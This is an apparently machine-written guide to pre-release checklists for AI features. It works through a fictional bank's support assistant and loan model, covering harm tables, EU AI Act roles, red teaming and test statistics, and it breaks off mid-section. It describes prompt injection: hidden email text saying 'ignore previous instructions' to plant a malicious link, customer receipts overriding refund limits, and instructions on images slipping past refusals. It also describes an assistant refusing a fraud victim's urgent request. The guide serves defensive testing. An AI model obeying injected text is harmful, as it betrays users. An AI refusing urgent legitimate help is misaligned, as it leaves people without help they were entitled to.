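# Checking an AI feature before release: harmful output, explanations, human override and training-data records

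## What a pre-release checklist is and who has to answer it

A pre-release checklist is a written list of questions that a company answers about a product before customers get it. Companies and research institutes have recently begun to write them for AI features. An AI feature is a part of a product that uses an AI model, together with its instructions, data, tools and screens. Examples include a search box that summarises its results and a program that ranks job applicants.

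The lists vary a good deal, but four subjects recur. The first is harmful output, meaning an answer or action of the feature that injures someone who sees it, relies on it or is its subject. The others are whether users can understand a decision, whether a person can overrule or stop the system, and what anyone knows about the data used to train it. The product team, who build the feature, have to answer the questions. Often a separate company, the model supplier, trained the model inside the feature, which makes some of the questions hard for the product team to answer honestly.

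### Two features at one bank

A fictional bank is about to release two AI features. Feature A is a customer-support assistant. It uses a language model that the bank buys access to, and it answers from the bank's own help pages. These pages are its retrieval corpus, meaning documents that the feature looks up while answering and that were not used to train the model. The assistant can also issue small refunds without anyone's approval. It will handle 200,000 conversations a month, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will occur about 20 times a month.

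Feature B recommends whether to approve or decline 5,000 loan applications a month from private customers. The bank trained the model itself on its past lending decisions, and a member of staff reviews every recommendation. The volume is far smaller than for Feature A, but the stakes for each person are higher. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, 50 people a month may be refused a loan they should have had or given one they cannot repay.

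### The parts of a checklist item

A usable checklist item has a question, a test that answers it, a pass mark, a record of evidence and a named person responsible for the item. Many lists include some form of "Is the system safe?", which is close to useless because two honest people can look at the same feature and give opposite answers, and neither can show the other to be wrong. Here is that question next to one item that could replace it for Feature A.

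| Part | The weak item | A usable item |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the system safe? | Can a customer talk the assistant into a refund that the bank's rules forbid? |
| Test | None | Two testers from outside the team make 300 attempts from a written list of tactics, on the exact version due for release, with the refund tool connected to a dummy ledger |
| Pass mark | None | No forbidden refund in 300 attempts |
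| Evidence | A tick | Transcripts, the ledger, the date, and the versions of the model, instructions and help pages |
| Named owner | "The team" | The product manager for payments, by name, with the authority to hold the release |

The team has to set the pass mark before the test. Otherwise, if the testers get two forbidden refunds through and the launch is on Thursday, somebody will argue that two is few enough to pass. The version numbers matter because teams change instructions up to the last day, and a result from last month's instructions doesn't describe the version being released. The bank would probably make this a blocking item, one that stops the release if it fails. If 300 attempts produce no failures, that puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

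The usable question covers only refunds, whereas the vague one covered everything. The bank will therefore need a couple of dozen such specific questions, and any hazard that nobody wrote an item for will go unchecked.

Published checklists mostly supply the question and leave the team to decide how to test it and what counts as a pass. *AI Fairness Checklist*, which Madaio and colleagues (2020) developed from work with practitioners, includes this item for the launch stage: "Enable functionality for rollback or shutdown in the event of unanticipated fairness-related harms". A sub-item adds: "Establish processes for deciding when to roll back or shut down". The sub-item is more useful, because a team can have a way to shut a feature down without having agreed when to use it. Neither line includes a test or a pass mark, so the bank would have to add a drill, a time limit, a log of the drill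 and the name of the person responsible. Madaio and colleagues offer the items as a starting point to customise and warn that completing them "will not guarantee fairness".

The *Principles in Action Playbook* of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, contains both kinds of question. Anyone who wants to launch can easily answer yes to "Is the system well-tested, with no major bugs". Another question is whether the team has provided "options for users to review, undo, or reject AI suggestions", which a reviewer can check by opening the feature and looking for those options.

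### Impact assessments, standards and safety cases

Companies keep several other documents that people loosely call checklists, and a single example shows how they differ. Suppose Feature B treats recent immigrants badly because they have short credit histories and the bank has lent to few of them.

An impact assessment consists of open questions about consequences, usually posed before anyone has built much. For a bank's loan applicants, the questions might include who they are, what happens to a family that the bank turns down, where that family would borrow instead, and whether anyone has asked them. The answers are written as paragraphs, and none of them counts as a pass.

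A checklist item on the same worry has to be a yes-or-no question. For example, among past borrowers who repaid in full, would Feature B have declined recent immigrants at a rate within two percentage points of the rate for everyone else? The bank can answer that in an afternoon by running the feature on old files, but it learns nothing about the family from the answer.

A standard sets requirements that an outsider can audit. It would require a bank to have and follow a procedure for finding the groups a system could disadvantage, and to keep records for an auditor to read. It would probably not mention immigrants specifically. A bank can meet such a standard and still release a poor loan model, though it should be less likely to do so without noticing.

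A safety case is an argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular use. Engineers in nuclear power and on the railways have written them for decades. For Feature B, the claim might be that recent immigrants face no materially worse treatment because the measured gap is small, staff see a warning on every file with a short history, and the bank re-measures the gap each quarter. A critic can dispute any of these reasons, or accept all three and deny that they are enough to support the claim. A checklist doesn't address that second objection, because a team can tick every item without anyone arguing that the items together make the feature fit to release.

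Real documents mix these forms. In the list by Madaio and colleagues, teams first consider "whether the system should exist". That question belongs in an impact assessment, and launch week is a bad time to consider it for the first time.

### Reading each step, or confirming afterwards

People use checklists in two ways, which the surgeon Atul Gawande describes in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009). He heard about them from Daniel Boorman, who wrote checklists for pilots at Boeing. With a READ-DO list, people read each step, carry it out and tick it off, much as they would follow a recipe. With a DO-CONFIRM list, they work from memory and experience, often separately, then stop together to confirm that nothing is missing.

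A release review suits a DO-CONFIRM checklist because the product team has already spent months on the feature, and no list could have set out each step in advance. A READ-DO checklist suits rare jobs in which the order matters or the person is under pressure, such as switching Feature A off at three in the morning. It also suits setting up the refund test, because a tester who forgets to connect the dummy ledger will pay out real money.

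Confirming from memory is a bigger problem in an office than in a cockpit. A pilot can look at the flaps to confirm that they are set, but a product manager who confirms that "we tested refunds" may be remembering a test of an earlier version, or a meeting at which someone promised a test. The item therefore needs a record of evidence, so that its owner can open the test transcripts at the pause.

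Gawande also insists that a checklist needs a pause point, a definite moment when people use it. Madaio and colleagues tie their items to meetings that software teams already hold, such as go/no-go discussions and ship reviews, and spread them over six stages from first idea to upkeep after launch. This gives teams time to act on the items, since a team that first reads a question two days before release can't run a two-week test to answer it. The two traditions differ on length. Boorman advised including only the steps that even skilled people could miss, ideally on a single page, while the Vector Institute has more than forty questions on deployment alone. A list that long may work for planning, but nobody will confirm every item carefully in one meeting, so a team that starts from one would do well to pick out its blocking items and put those on the page it uses in the meeting.

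### What the supplier's tests leave out

Suppliers of large language models test them before release, often at length, but for Feature A the supplier's results cover only part of the product team's checklist. The bank is releasing the model with additions that did not exist when the supplier ran its tests.

The bank adds instructions, help pages and a refund tool to the model, and each can cause problems. Suppose the instructions include "settle complaints in the first conversation wherever possible". This is harmless advice for a system that only writes text, but it consistently pushes an assistant that can issue refunds towards paying. If a help page still gives last year's overdraft fee, the assistant will repeat it, and testing the model alone could not reveal the error because the error is in the page. The refund tool lets a customer who manipulates the assistant get money rather than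 just an embarrassing screenshot. The bank can learn how often these problems occur only by testing the assembled feature.

The product team also depends on the supplier. It cannot inspect the supplier's training data, and it does not know which weaknesses the supplier found and failed to fix. It needs the supplier to disclose known limitations and to give notice before changing the model, since a new version puts every earlier result in doubt. The checklist should record each of these as a separate item and assign it to a person at the bank who has to obtain the answer, because "the supplier handles that" is not evidence.

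Feature B has no outside supplier. The bank trained the model, so it can look up anything about the training data, provided that someone kept records, but it has no one else's tests to rely on.

Inside a company, the owner of an item should be someone who can act on a bad answer. It helps if a different person checks the answer. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary rulebook for model suppliers, includes a similar separation for the most serious risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a supplier must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people who hold them staff, money, information and computing power. A bank's product team is much smaller and the Code does not bind it, but it can easily adopt two of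 the roles. The payments manager owns the refund item, and someone who does not report to her reads the transcripts.

### Roles and dates in the EU AI Act

European law divides the companies' roles somewhat differently. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use, and a company that builds a system around someone else's model is a "downstream provider". The bank is therefore both provider and deployer of both its features, although teams that buy a model often assume they are only deployers. The model supplier is the provider of the model inside Feature A.

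The Act imposes heavier duties on some uses of AI than on others. A system is high-risk if it has a listed use, such as hiring or credit, or is a safety component in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example, so Feature B is high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems have duties that include human oversight, information for those who use the system, and data quality. Feature A is not on the list, and the main duty for it is to let customers know that they are dealing with an AI.

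A company that really is only a deployer can become a provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's text of *Article 25* gives three ways:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The bank buys a loan-scoring product and relabels it.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk. The bank retrains the product in a way that the vendor's own assessment did not foresee.
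- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. The bank licenses a general office assistant and sets it to rate loan applicants.

The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It does not have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one, so a product team should check its contracts for such a term. Separately, a company that supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and help it will give.

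These provisions do not yet apply to loan models. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 25. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, which gives Feature B about a year, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation also made suppliers liable to fines for breaching their duties to cooperate. Clancy (2026) points out in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the duty to tell customers about a chatbot was not postponed, so Feature A's smaller duty already applies.

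Late technical standards were one of the reasons for the delay. A company that conforms to a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since finished one standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The rest are still in development, so the bank has to set and defend its own pass marks for most items on its checklist.

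The timetable also gives the bank an incentive to launch early. If it puts Feature B into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the feature's design changes significantly after that date. The advantage may not last, because lenders have to rework their models as the economy shifts, and the first significant redesign brings in the full set of duties, including a formal conformity assessment. The bank would then need records of how it built and tested the original, which it will have only if the team kept them before the first release.

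## Which harmful outputs to look for

Before the bank can write checklist items about harmful output, it has to decide what counts as harm. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards agency's profile of generative AI risks, says in a footnote that harm means making things worse than some baseline. NIST prefers examples in which a person is worse off than they would have been with no AI at all. Feature A answers questions that staff used to answer by phone, so a fair baseline is what a competent member of staff would have told the customer.

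Harmful output leaves someone worse off. People often confuse it with other failures, such as factual errors and breaches of company policy, which can be harmless. If a bank's assistant gets the year of the bank's founding wrong, no customer is worse off, but if it misquotes the overdraft fee, a customer can lose money. An assistant that chats about football despite an instruction to stick to banking breaches policy without harming anyone.

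Misuse and security breaches are harder to separate from harmful output because they can overlap with it. Misuse depends on what the user intends. A customer who gets the assistant to polish a fake invoice is misusing it, and the invoice is also harmful output, since the customer will use it to cheat whoever receives it. A thief who copies chat logs from a server has breached the bank's security, but the feature produced no output. If the thief gets the same logs by asking the assistant, that is both a breach and a harmful output, and the product team can't leave it to the security department.

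Harmful outputs reach people in roughly six ways:

- Someone relies on false information. A customer overdraws because the assistant quoted too low a fee.
- The feature treats people unfairly. Feature B declines sound applicants from one group more often than others.
- The feature abuses someone, for instance by insulting or threatening a customer.
- It leaks confidential data, such as another customer's balance.
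- It helps with wrongdoing, and the victim is usually somebody outside the conversation.
- It makes a commitment or takes an action that nobody authorised. The injured party may then be the bank, which relies on the assistant to apply its refund rules.

A tester who only plays the customer and reads the replies will find the first and third kinds fairly easily. The others are harder to find this way because they tend either to harm people who never see the conversation or to appear only when someone compares many conversations.

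### A harm table for Feature A

The bank can now draw up a table with one row for each harm. The figures are invented, but a real bank could get the number of people exposed from its phone logs of how many customers call about each subject. Severity runs from 1 (a few wasted minutes or euros) to 5 (danger to someone's life). Likelihood runs from 1 (less than once a year) through 3 (a few times a month) to 5 (hundreds of times a month).

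| What could happen | Who is affected | People exposed each month | Severity | Likelihood | Product | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fobs off a customer who reports a fraud in progress | The customer | 400 | 4 | 3 | 12 | Partly |
| Quotes last year's overdraft fee | The customer | 6,000 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Promises a payment holiday the bank doesn't offer | The borrower | 900 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Mostly, by honouring it |
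| Grants fewer refunds to people writing in a second language | Those customers | 30,000 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Only if the bank notices |
| Gives one holder of a joint account the other's new address | The other holder | 40 | 5 | 1 | 5 | No |
| Pays a refund the rules forbid | The bank | The bank alone | 1 | 4 | 4 | Sometimes |

The top row shows how a team fills one in. A customer writes that someone is emptying her account. The assistant mistakes her question about account access for a request to break into an account and declines to answer, or it offers her a form with a two-day reply time. She could lose her savings in that time, so the severity is 4. About 400 customers a month write about a fraud in progress, and in a trial the assistant gave one in a hundred of them one of these responses. That makes about four cases a month, so the likelihood is 3. The bank can repay the money later, but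 it can't undo an eviction if her rent payment bounced in the meantime.

The address row is there because the assistant reads the customer's account record to issue refunds, and on a joint account that record holds both people's details. A woman who has left a violent partner may tell the bank her new address before she closes the account. If he then asks the assistant to confirm the address "we" have on file, it could tell him where she lives.

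### Severity times likelihood

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. People commonly calculate this by multiplying a score for each, which here ranks the address leak fifth out of six, with half the score of the overdraft fee. If the release meeting only has time for the top four rows, nobody will discuss the leak.

The scores are only ranks, but multiplying them treats a severity of 5 as two and a half times as bad as a severity of 2. If 300 customers each pay €15 more than the assistant told them, they lose a total of €4,500 a month. The bank can repay all of that, but it can't make the address secret again.

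The likelihood score for a rare event is also mostly guesswork. Raising the address leak's likelihood from 1 to 2 would double its product, making it equal to the fee's. One leak every two years would be one in 4.8 million conversations, which is far too rare to detect with any test the bank could afford.

The bank would do better to read the last column first and treat any harm of severity 4 or 5 that it cannot undo as a blocking item, whatever its likelihood. It can then reasonably rank the rest by multiplying severity by likelihood, since those harms happen often enough to be counted and can mostly be repaired with money.

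The bank can limit which irreversible harms block a release by requiring a traceable path from the feature as built to the injury. Without that limit it would never release anything, because people can always imagine another disaster. The pass mark can also be a barrier in the design instead of a test result. Here, the engineers can remove the other holder's address from what the assistant can read, and a tester can confirm in ten minutes that it is gone.

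### Testing the whole product

The table covers only the harms that somebody thought of. Testers can find others by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful output. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's team does this. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

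They break each failure down into the system under test, the actor, the techniques the actor uses, the weakness those techniques exploit, and the impact. For the address leak, the system is the assistant and its view of the account, the actor is the former partner, and the technique is a friendly request to confirm an address. The weakness is a record that mixes two people's data, and the impact is that he finds her.

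The team plays both hostile actors and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't trying to get it. They also advise starting from the impact and working backwards to how it could happen, which suits a team that already has a harm table.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple tricks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated attacks, and sometimes better. Software that generates attacks and scores the replies lets a team test far more widely, but people still have to choose what to look for. An AI model can reliably label hate speech but is less reliable on medicine or cybersecurity, so the team brought in specialists for those subjects. Harms such as bias and offensive content were also harder to measure than ordinary security holes, because people disagree about what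 counts and the same prompt can give a different answer each time. The last of their eight lessons is that the work never ends, and the realistic aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth by repeatedly attacking the system and fixing the weaknesses found.

The most important lesson for a company buying its model is that red teaming and benchmarking are different jobs. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts for comparing models. It covers only harms already defined, and it doesn't account for where the model will be used. One customer might use a model to write short stories and another might use it to summarise patient records, where a mistake could do far more damage.

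Other failures lie outside the model's text. In one operation, the testers found that a video-processing application relied on an outdated component, so an attacker could upload a specially made file and potentially reach the company's internal systems. No test of the language model would have revealed that. In another, a model that accepts text and pictures usually refused illegal requests when the testers typed them, but often complied when they put the instructions on an image. If the bank adds an option to upload photographs of receipts a week before launch, it will have learned little from its earlier tests of typed messages about how the model handles photographs.

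Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their own practice. They don't report how often each kind of failure turned up, or compare these products with others that had no red teaming, so we can't tell from their account how much harm the work prevented. The models are also at least two years old, and some of the tricks probably no longer work on current ones, but a better model would not have fixed the outdated video component.

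### Instructions inside documents

An AI feature that reads documents can follow instructions contained in them. A language model receives its company's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents as text, and it often has difficulty distinguishing instructions from material it should only read. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show the user a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant shows the link, which appears to come from a tool the user trusts. The scammer can do this without access to the system and without any mistake by the user.

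Feature A's help pages are fairly safe from planted instructions because only the bank's staff can edit them. A receipt that a customer uploads to support a refund is riskier because the customer controls what it says. The checklist should therefore list every source of text the feature reads and who can write to it. For each source that outsiders can write to, it should also list the worst thing the feature could do if it obeyed what they wrote.

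Filtering incoming text and training models to prioritize some instructions over others both help, but Bullwinkel and colleagues think neither removes the risk. They advise assuming that a model which reads untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information it has been able to read. The bank's refund limit therefore belongs in the refund tool's own code, because an uploaded receipt might override an instruction telling the assistant not to exceed the limit.

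### Air Canada's chatbot and Google's summaries

The best-known case of a chatbot costing its owner money, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved no attack on the chatbot. It was a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the reduction, and should "kindly do so within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". In the same reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page on Air Canada's site that ruled out claims after travel.

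Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within the 90 days, and got nothing. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision did not come from a court, as Business Law Today notes, so it is better evidence of how the failure happened than of what courts will do.

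Air Canada's chatbot would have passed plausible checks for politeness, data leaks and links to the right policy. To catch a fault like this one, the bank would need to check whether its assistant ever promises something that the bank's published terms rule out. The owner of each page that contains a price, a deadline or a condition writes five questions about it. At least one should come from a customer who has already acted, such as "I've already flown, can I still claim?" Somebody else then compares the assistant's answers with the page, and a single promise that contradicts it is a fail. This would take the bank a few days. The test would work for any kind of chatbot, which matters because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its own.

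The bank also needs to test the assistant with questions that none of its pages answer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots responding to such questions with invented answers that sound like policy. The assistant passes only if it says it doesn't know and transfers the customer to a person.

*You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a German case in which the victims were two Munich publishers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above its search results, had linked them to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources made that connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich rejected this argument, treated the summaries as Google's own statements and held the company directly liable.

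The Air Canada item would have missed this fault, because no Google page contradicted the summaries and the publishers they harmed weren't the ones asking the questions. The bank's harm table has no row for it either. Customers will ask the assistant whether a shop on their statement is a fraud, so the bank should add a row for businesses the assistant wrongly accuses. A tester can ask about 50 real shops and check every accusation against its source.

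### Hard cases for the definition

Some harmful outputs are true. The address in the joint-account example was dangerous because it was correct, and a test that only compares answers with the facts would pass it. By contrast, if the assistant correctly tells a borrower that she has missed three payments and could lose her home, she may be distressed, but a competent member of staff would have told her the same. She is no worse off than the baseline, so the answer isn't harmful output, although the bank should still care how the assistant words it.

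A refusal can also harm someone. The customer in the fraud row saw nothing false or offensive, but she lost her savings because the assistant would not tell her how to freeze her account. The bank had put the assistant where its phone number used to be, so she spent the time she had to freeze the account asking the assistant instead of looking for help elsewhere.

A test that counts every refusal as a pass would give full marks to an assistant that refuses everything. So the bank needs a second set of messages, urgent and legitimate, where refusing counts as a failure. It might write 100 reports of lost cards and frauds in progress, some panicky and badly spelt, and require every first reply to include the number for freezing an account. Conversations with people in distress are harder to mark. Bullwinkel and colleagues had testers play users who had lost a loved one or talked about harming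 themselves, and they are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones. Those guidelines include the effect on the user, which a tester can't judge just by checking whether the chatbot declined.

The definition fits least well when each output is acceptable but the outputs as a whole are biased. Suppose Feature B also wrote a two-line summary of each loan file for the staff member reviewing it. The summaries tend to open with the short credit history for recent immigrants and with the salary for everyone else. Every summary is accurate, and no applicant could point to a sentence that harmed them. Yet across 5,000 files a month, the order of the facts could well change some decisions.

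To deal with this, the bank has to assess the summaries as a set. Bullwinkel and colleagues did something similar with an image generator. They wrote prompts that didn't specify people's gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Counting across 50 pictures can reveal a pattern that a single picture of a male boss can't. The bank could take 200 files, produce two versions of each that differ only in the applicant's country of birth, and count how often each version's summary opens with the bad news.

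### NIST's list and what the bank can test

A team that wants a ready-made list of harms can start with the twelve risks in NIST's profile. NIST separates risks that arise in a model or system, in a particular application, and across a whole economy or society. A product team can reach only some of these. For Feature A, the twelve sort roughly like this:

| What the bank can do | Risks on NIST's list |
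|---|---|
| Test the assembled feature | Confabulation (confident false statements); dangerous, violent or hateful content |
| Test part of the risk | Data privacy; harmful bias or homogenisation; information security; human-AI configuration (such as trusting the system too much) |
| Ask the supplier | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information; intellectual property; environmental impacts; value chain and component integration |
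| Little or nothing | Obscene, degrading or abusive imagery; information integrity (such as mass disinformation) |

A team could easily mark the second row as complete too early. The bank can test whether the assistant reveals account records, but not whether the supplier's model has memorised personal data from its training. The bank can also compare how the assistant treats different groups of customers, but that won't show whether ten banks using the same model are all failing the same people, which is part of what NIST means by homogenisation.

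The list also omits some of the harms that matter most for Feature A. None of its twelve definitions covers a system that takes an unauthorised action or withholds urgent help. A bank that copied the list would have no item for forbidden refunds or for failing to help a customer whose account is being emptied.

NIST published the profile in July 2024 and still lists it, for voluntary use, on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The parent document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST makes matching cuts to the profile, the entries on bias, information integrity and environmental impacts are the most likely to change. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an order of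 29 September 2026 also directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The bank should record which version of the list it used. It should keep its own rows on unfair treatment whatever NIST decides, because its customers could still suffer that harm.

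## What a clean test result proves

Suppose the bank runs 600 test conversations with Feature A and finds no harmful output. Testers call this a clean test result. It rules out high failure rates but not low ones, though people in a release meeting will tend to take it as proof that the assistant does no harm. A short calculation shows which rates it rules out.

### The rule of three

If the assistant gives a harmful answer in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that one conversation is clean, meaning it has no harmful answer, is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. In a test of 600 conversations, the bank would get an entirely clean result about once in 180,000 tries if p were 2 percent, but more than half the time if p were 0.1 percent.

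Statisticians usually set the upper bound on the failure rate at the value p for which n tests would have a 5 percent chance of producing no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean test at 95 percent confidence.

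The bound for 600 clean tests is 3/600, or 0.5 percent. Feature A handles 200,000 conversations a month, so it could pass all 600 tests and still give 1,000 harmful answers a month. The real number may be zero, but the bank can't learn that from 600 tests. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests and would still allow 20 harmful answers a month.

The 95 percent describes the test method: if the true rate were 0.5 percent or higher, a test of this size would come out clean at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that this assistant's rate is below 0.5 percent, because that probability also depends on what the bank had reason to believe before the test.

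The same approach works when the test finds failures. One failure in 600 raises the bound to about 0.8 percent, and two raise it to just over 1 percent. Feature B rarely needs the rule, because a loan model makes mistakes often enough for the bank to estimate the rate directly by counting them in old files.

### How often a bad system passes

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to eight public test suites. She calculates the chance of false certification, which here means that a system with a given harm rate produces no harmful output and so appears safe. For two well-known sets of hostile prompts, the chances are roughly these:

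| True harm rate | StrongREJECT (313 prompts) | AdvBench (520 prompts) | Prompts needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 95% | 29,956 |

Both suites are large enough to catch a harm that occurs once in a hundred prompts. If the harm occurs once in a thousand prompts, the most likely outcome is still a clean result. Even the largest suite Kaur examined, with 2,100 questions, would miss a harm that rare 12 percent of the time.

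The harm rates in the table are assumptions, since few companies publish real ones. The only fact the calculation uses about each suite is its size, so the table doesn't rank the suites by quality. Kaur also assumes that the prompts are independent, which is often false.

Comparing the harm rates of two systems takes more tests than putting an upper limit on the rate of one. If the supplier offers a new model that may cut the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the bank would need to run about 3,700 prompts on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If a team runs only 300 prompts on each and sees three failures from one version and one from the other, it has very little evidence about which is better.

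### What counts as one test

Testers often write a few dozen prompts and then produce variations on each. The variations tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the bank's 600 messages are 24 families of 25, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 600 messages then carry about as much information as 176 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.5 to 1.7 percent, or 3,400 conversations a month. Kaur calls this a rough approximation. A statistician would model the correlation directly, but that would also raise the bound.

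A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so a single run may miss an intermittent fault. If a message produces a faulty answer one time in twenty, three runs will miss the fault 86 percent of the time, and 100 runs will miss it less than 1 percent of the time.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four models 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, first three times each, as a benchmark might, and then 100 times each. Two small open models, Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS-20B, scored similarly on the short test, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. But over 100 runs of each prompt, 19.5 percent of Gemma's answers failed, compared with 7.8 percent of GPT-OSS's.

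Those percentages depend heavily on the definition of failure. The AI model that marked the answers counted gibberish as a failure, along with any reply to a harmful request that wasn't an explicit refusal. When only answers with harmful content were counted, the rates were 5.4 and 1.3 percent. Repetition also can't explain the whole gap between the short test and the long one, because three runs of every prompt estimate the same average as 100 runs, only less precisely. On the short test's scale, Gemma's 100-run answers would score about 0.88, so the two tests probably differed in their marking as well. The more dependable finding is that every model had fewer failure-free prompts once Broadwater repeated them.

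Broadwater puts the cost of running 225 prompts 50 times each at $0.95, and found that the estimates settled after 20 to 50 runs. But running six messages 100 times each bounds the failure rate for those six messages only. To estimate how often customers get harmful answers, the bank should run 600 different messages once each. It can keep repeated runs for the messages where a single bad answer would matter most, such as reports of a fraud in progress.

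Customers also send more than one message. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as AI companions, with another model playing a user who pushed for harmful behaviour. On average, 9.8 percent of one-reply conversations were unsafe, compared with 28.1 percent of seven-reply conversations. The first reply was unsafe in only 16 percent of the unsafe seven-reply conversations. A banking assistant faces different pressures and will have different rates. But a bank that tests single questions has bounded only the rate of unsafe first replies, so each of its tests should be a whole conversation of realistic length.

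*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that testing one phrasing of each request understates how much a model's safety varies with phrasing and language. A clean test in polished English doesn't cover the about 30,000 people a month who write to Feature A in a second language.

### Ordinary customers and determined ones

The bound applies only to the kind of input the bank sampled. Kaur compared the prompts in two hostile test suites with 9,089 messages people had sent to real chatbots. By her measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. An assistant could refuse all 600 requests for help with money laundering and still misquote the overdraft fee every day. And if 5 percent of hostile prompts succeed, the bank shouldn't expect 10,000 harmful answers a month, because few customers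 send such prompts.

The bank therefore needs to treat two questions separately. The first is how often the harm happens in normal use. The bank can estimate this by drawing messages at random from its phone and email records, running them through the feature, and multiplying the failure rate by the monthly volume. The rule of three is designed for this kind of random sample.

The second question is whether a determined user can cause the harm. If testers can reproduce even one success, the answer is yes, however low the success rate. A low rate offers little protection because an attacker can keep trying. By the same arithmetic as in the clean test, if a trick gets a forbidden refund 0.5 percent of the time, someone who tries it 600 times has a 95 percent chance of at least one refund, and a short program can make 600 attempts overnight. The bank needs a cap on attempts as well as the refund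 limit in the tool's own code.

A clean result from hostile testing is harder to interpret. Skilled testers change their approach after each refusal, so their attempts aren't independent. Kaur would count an expert's hundred connected attempts as one trial. If the two testers in the bank's refund item improvise, their 300 attempts are closer to two trials than to 300. If they stick to the written list of tactics, more of their attempts count as separate trials, but the result covers only those tactics.

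Kaur's remedy is a positive control, a system known to have the fault. An engineer at the bank could make a copy of the assistant without the refund rules in its instructions and give the testers both versions without saying which is which. If they can't get a forbidden refund out of the weakened copy, their failure against the real one means little. If they would break a faulty assistant 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time, a single clean campaign would cut the odds that the assistant is faulty by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 of them to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts. Her percentages are illustrative, and hardly any company publishes its real ones.

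### When an AI model marks the answers

Nobody at the bank will read 30,000 conversations, so the team will probably use a judge model, an AI model that labels outputs as harmful or harmless. A judge has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The share it flags in a test combines correct flags and false alarms:

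flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

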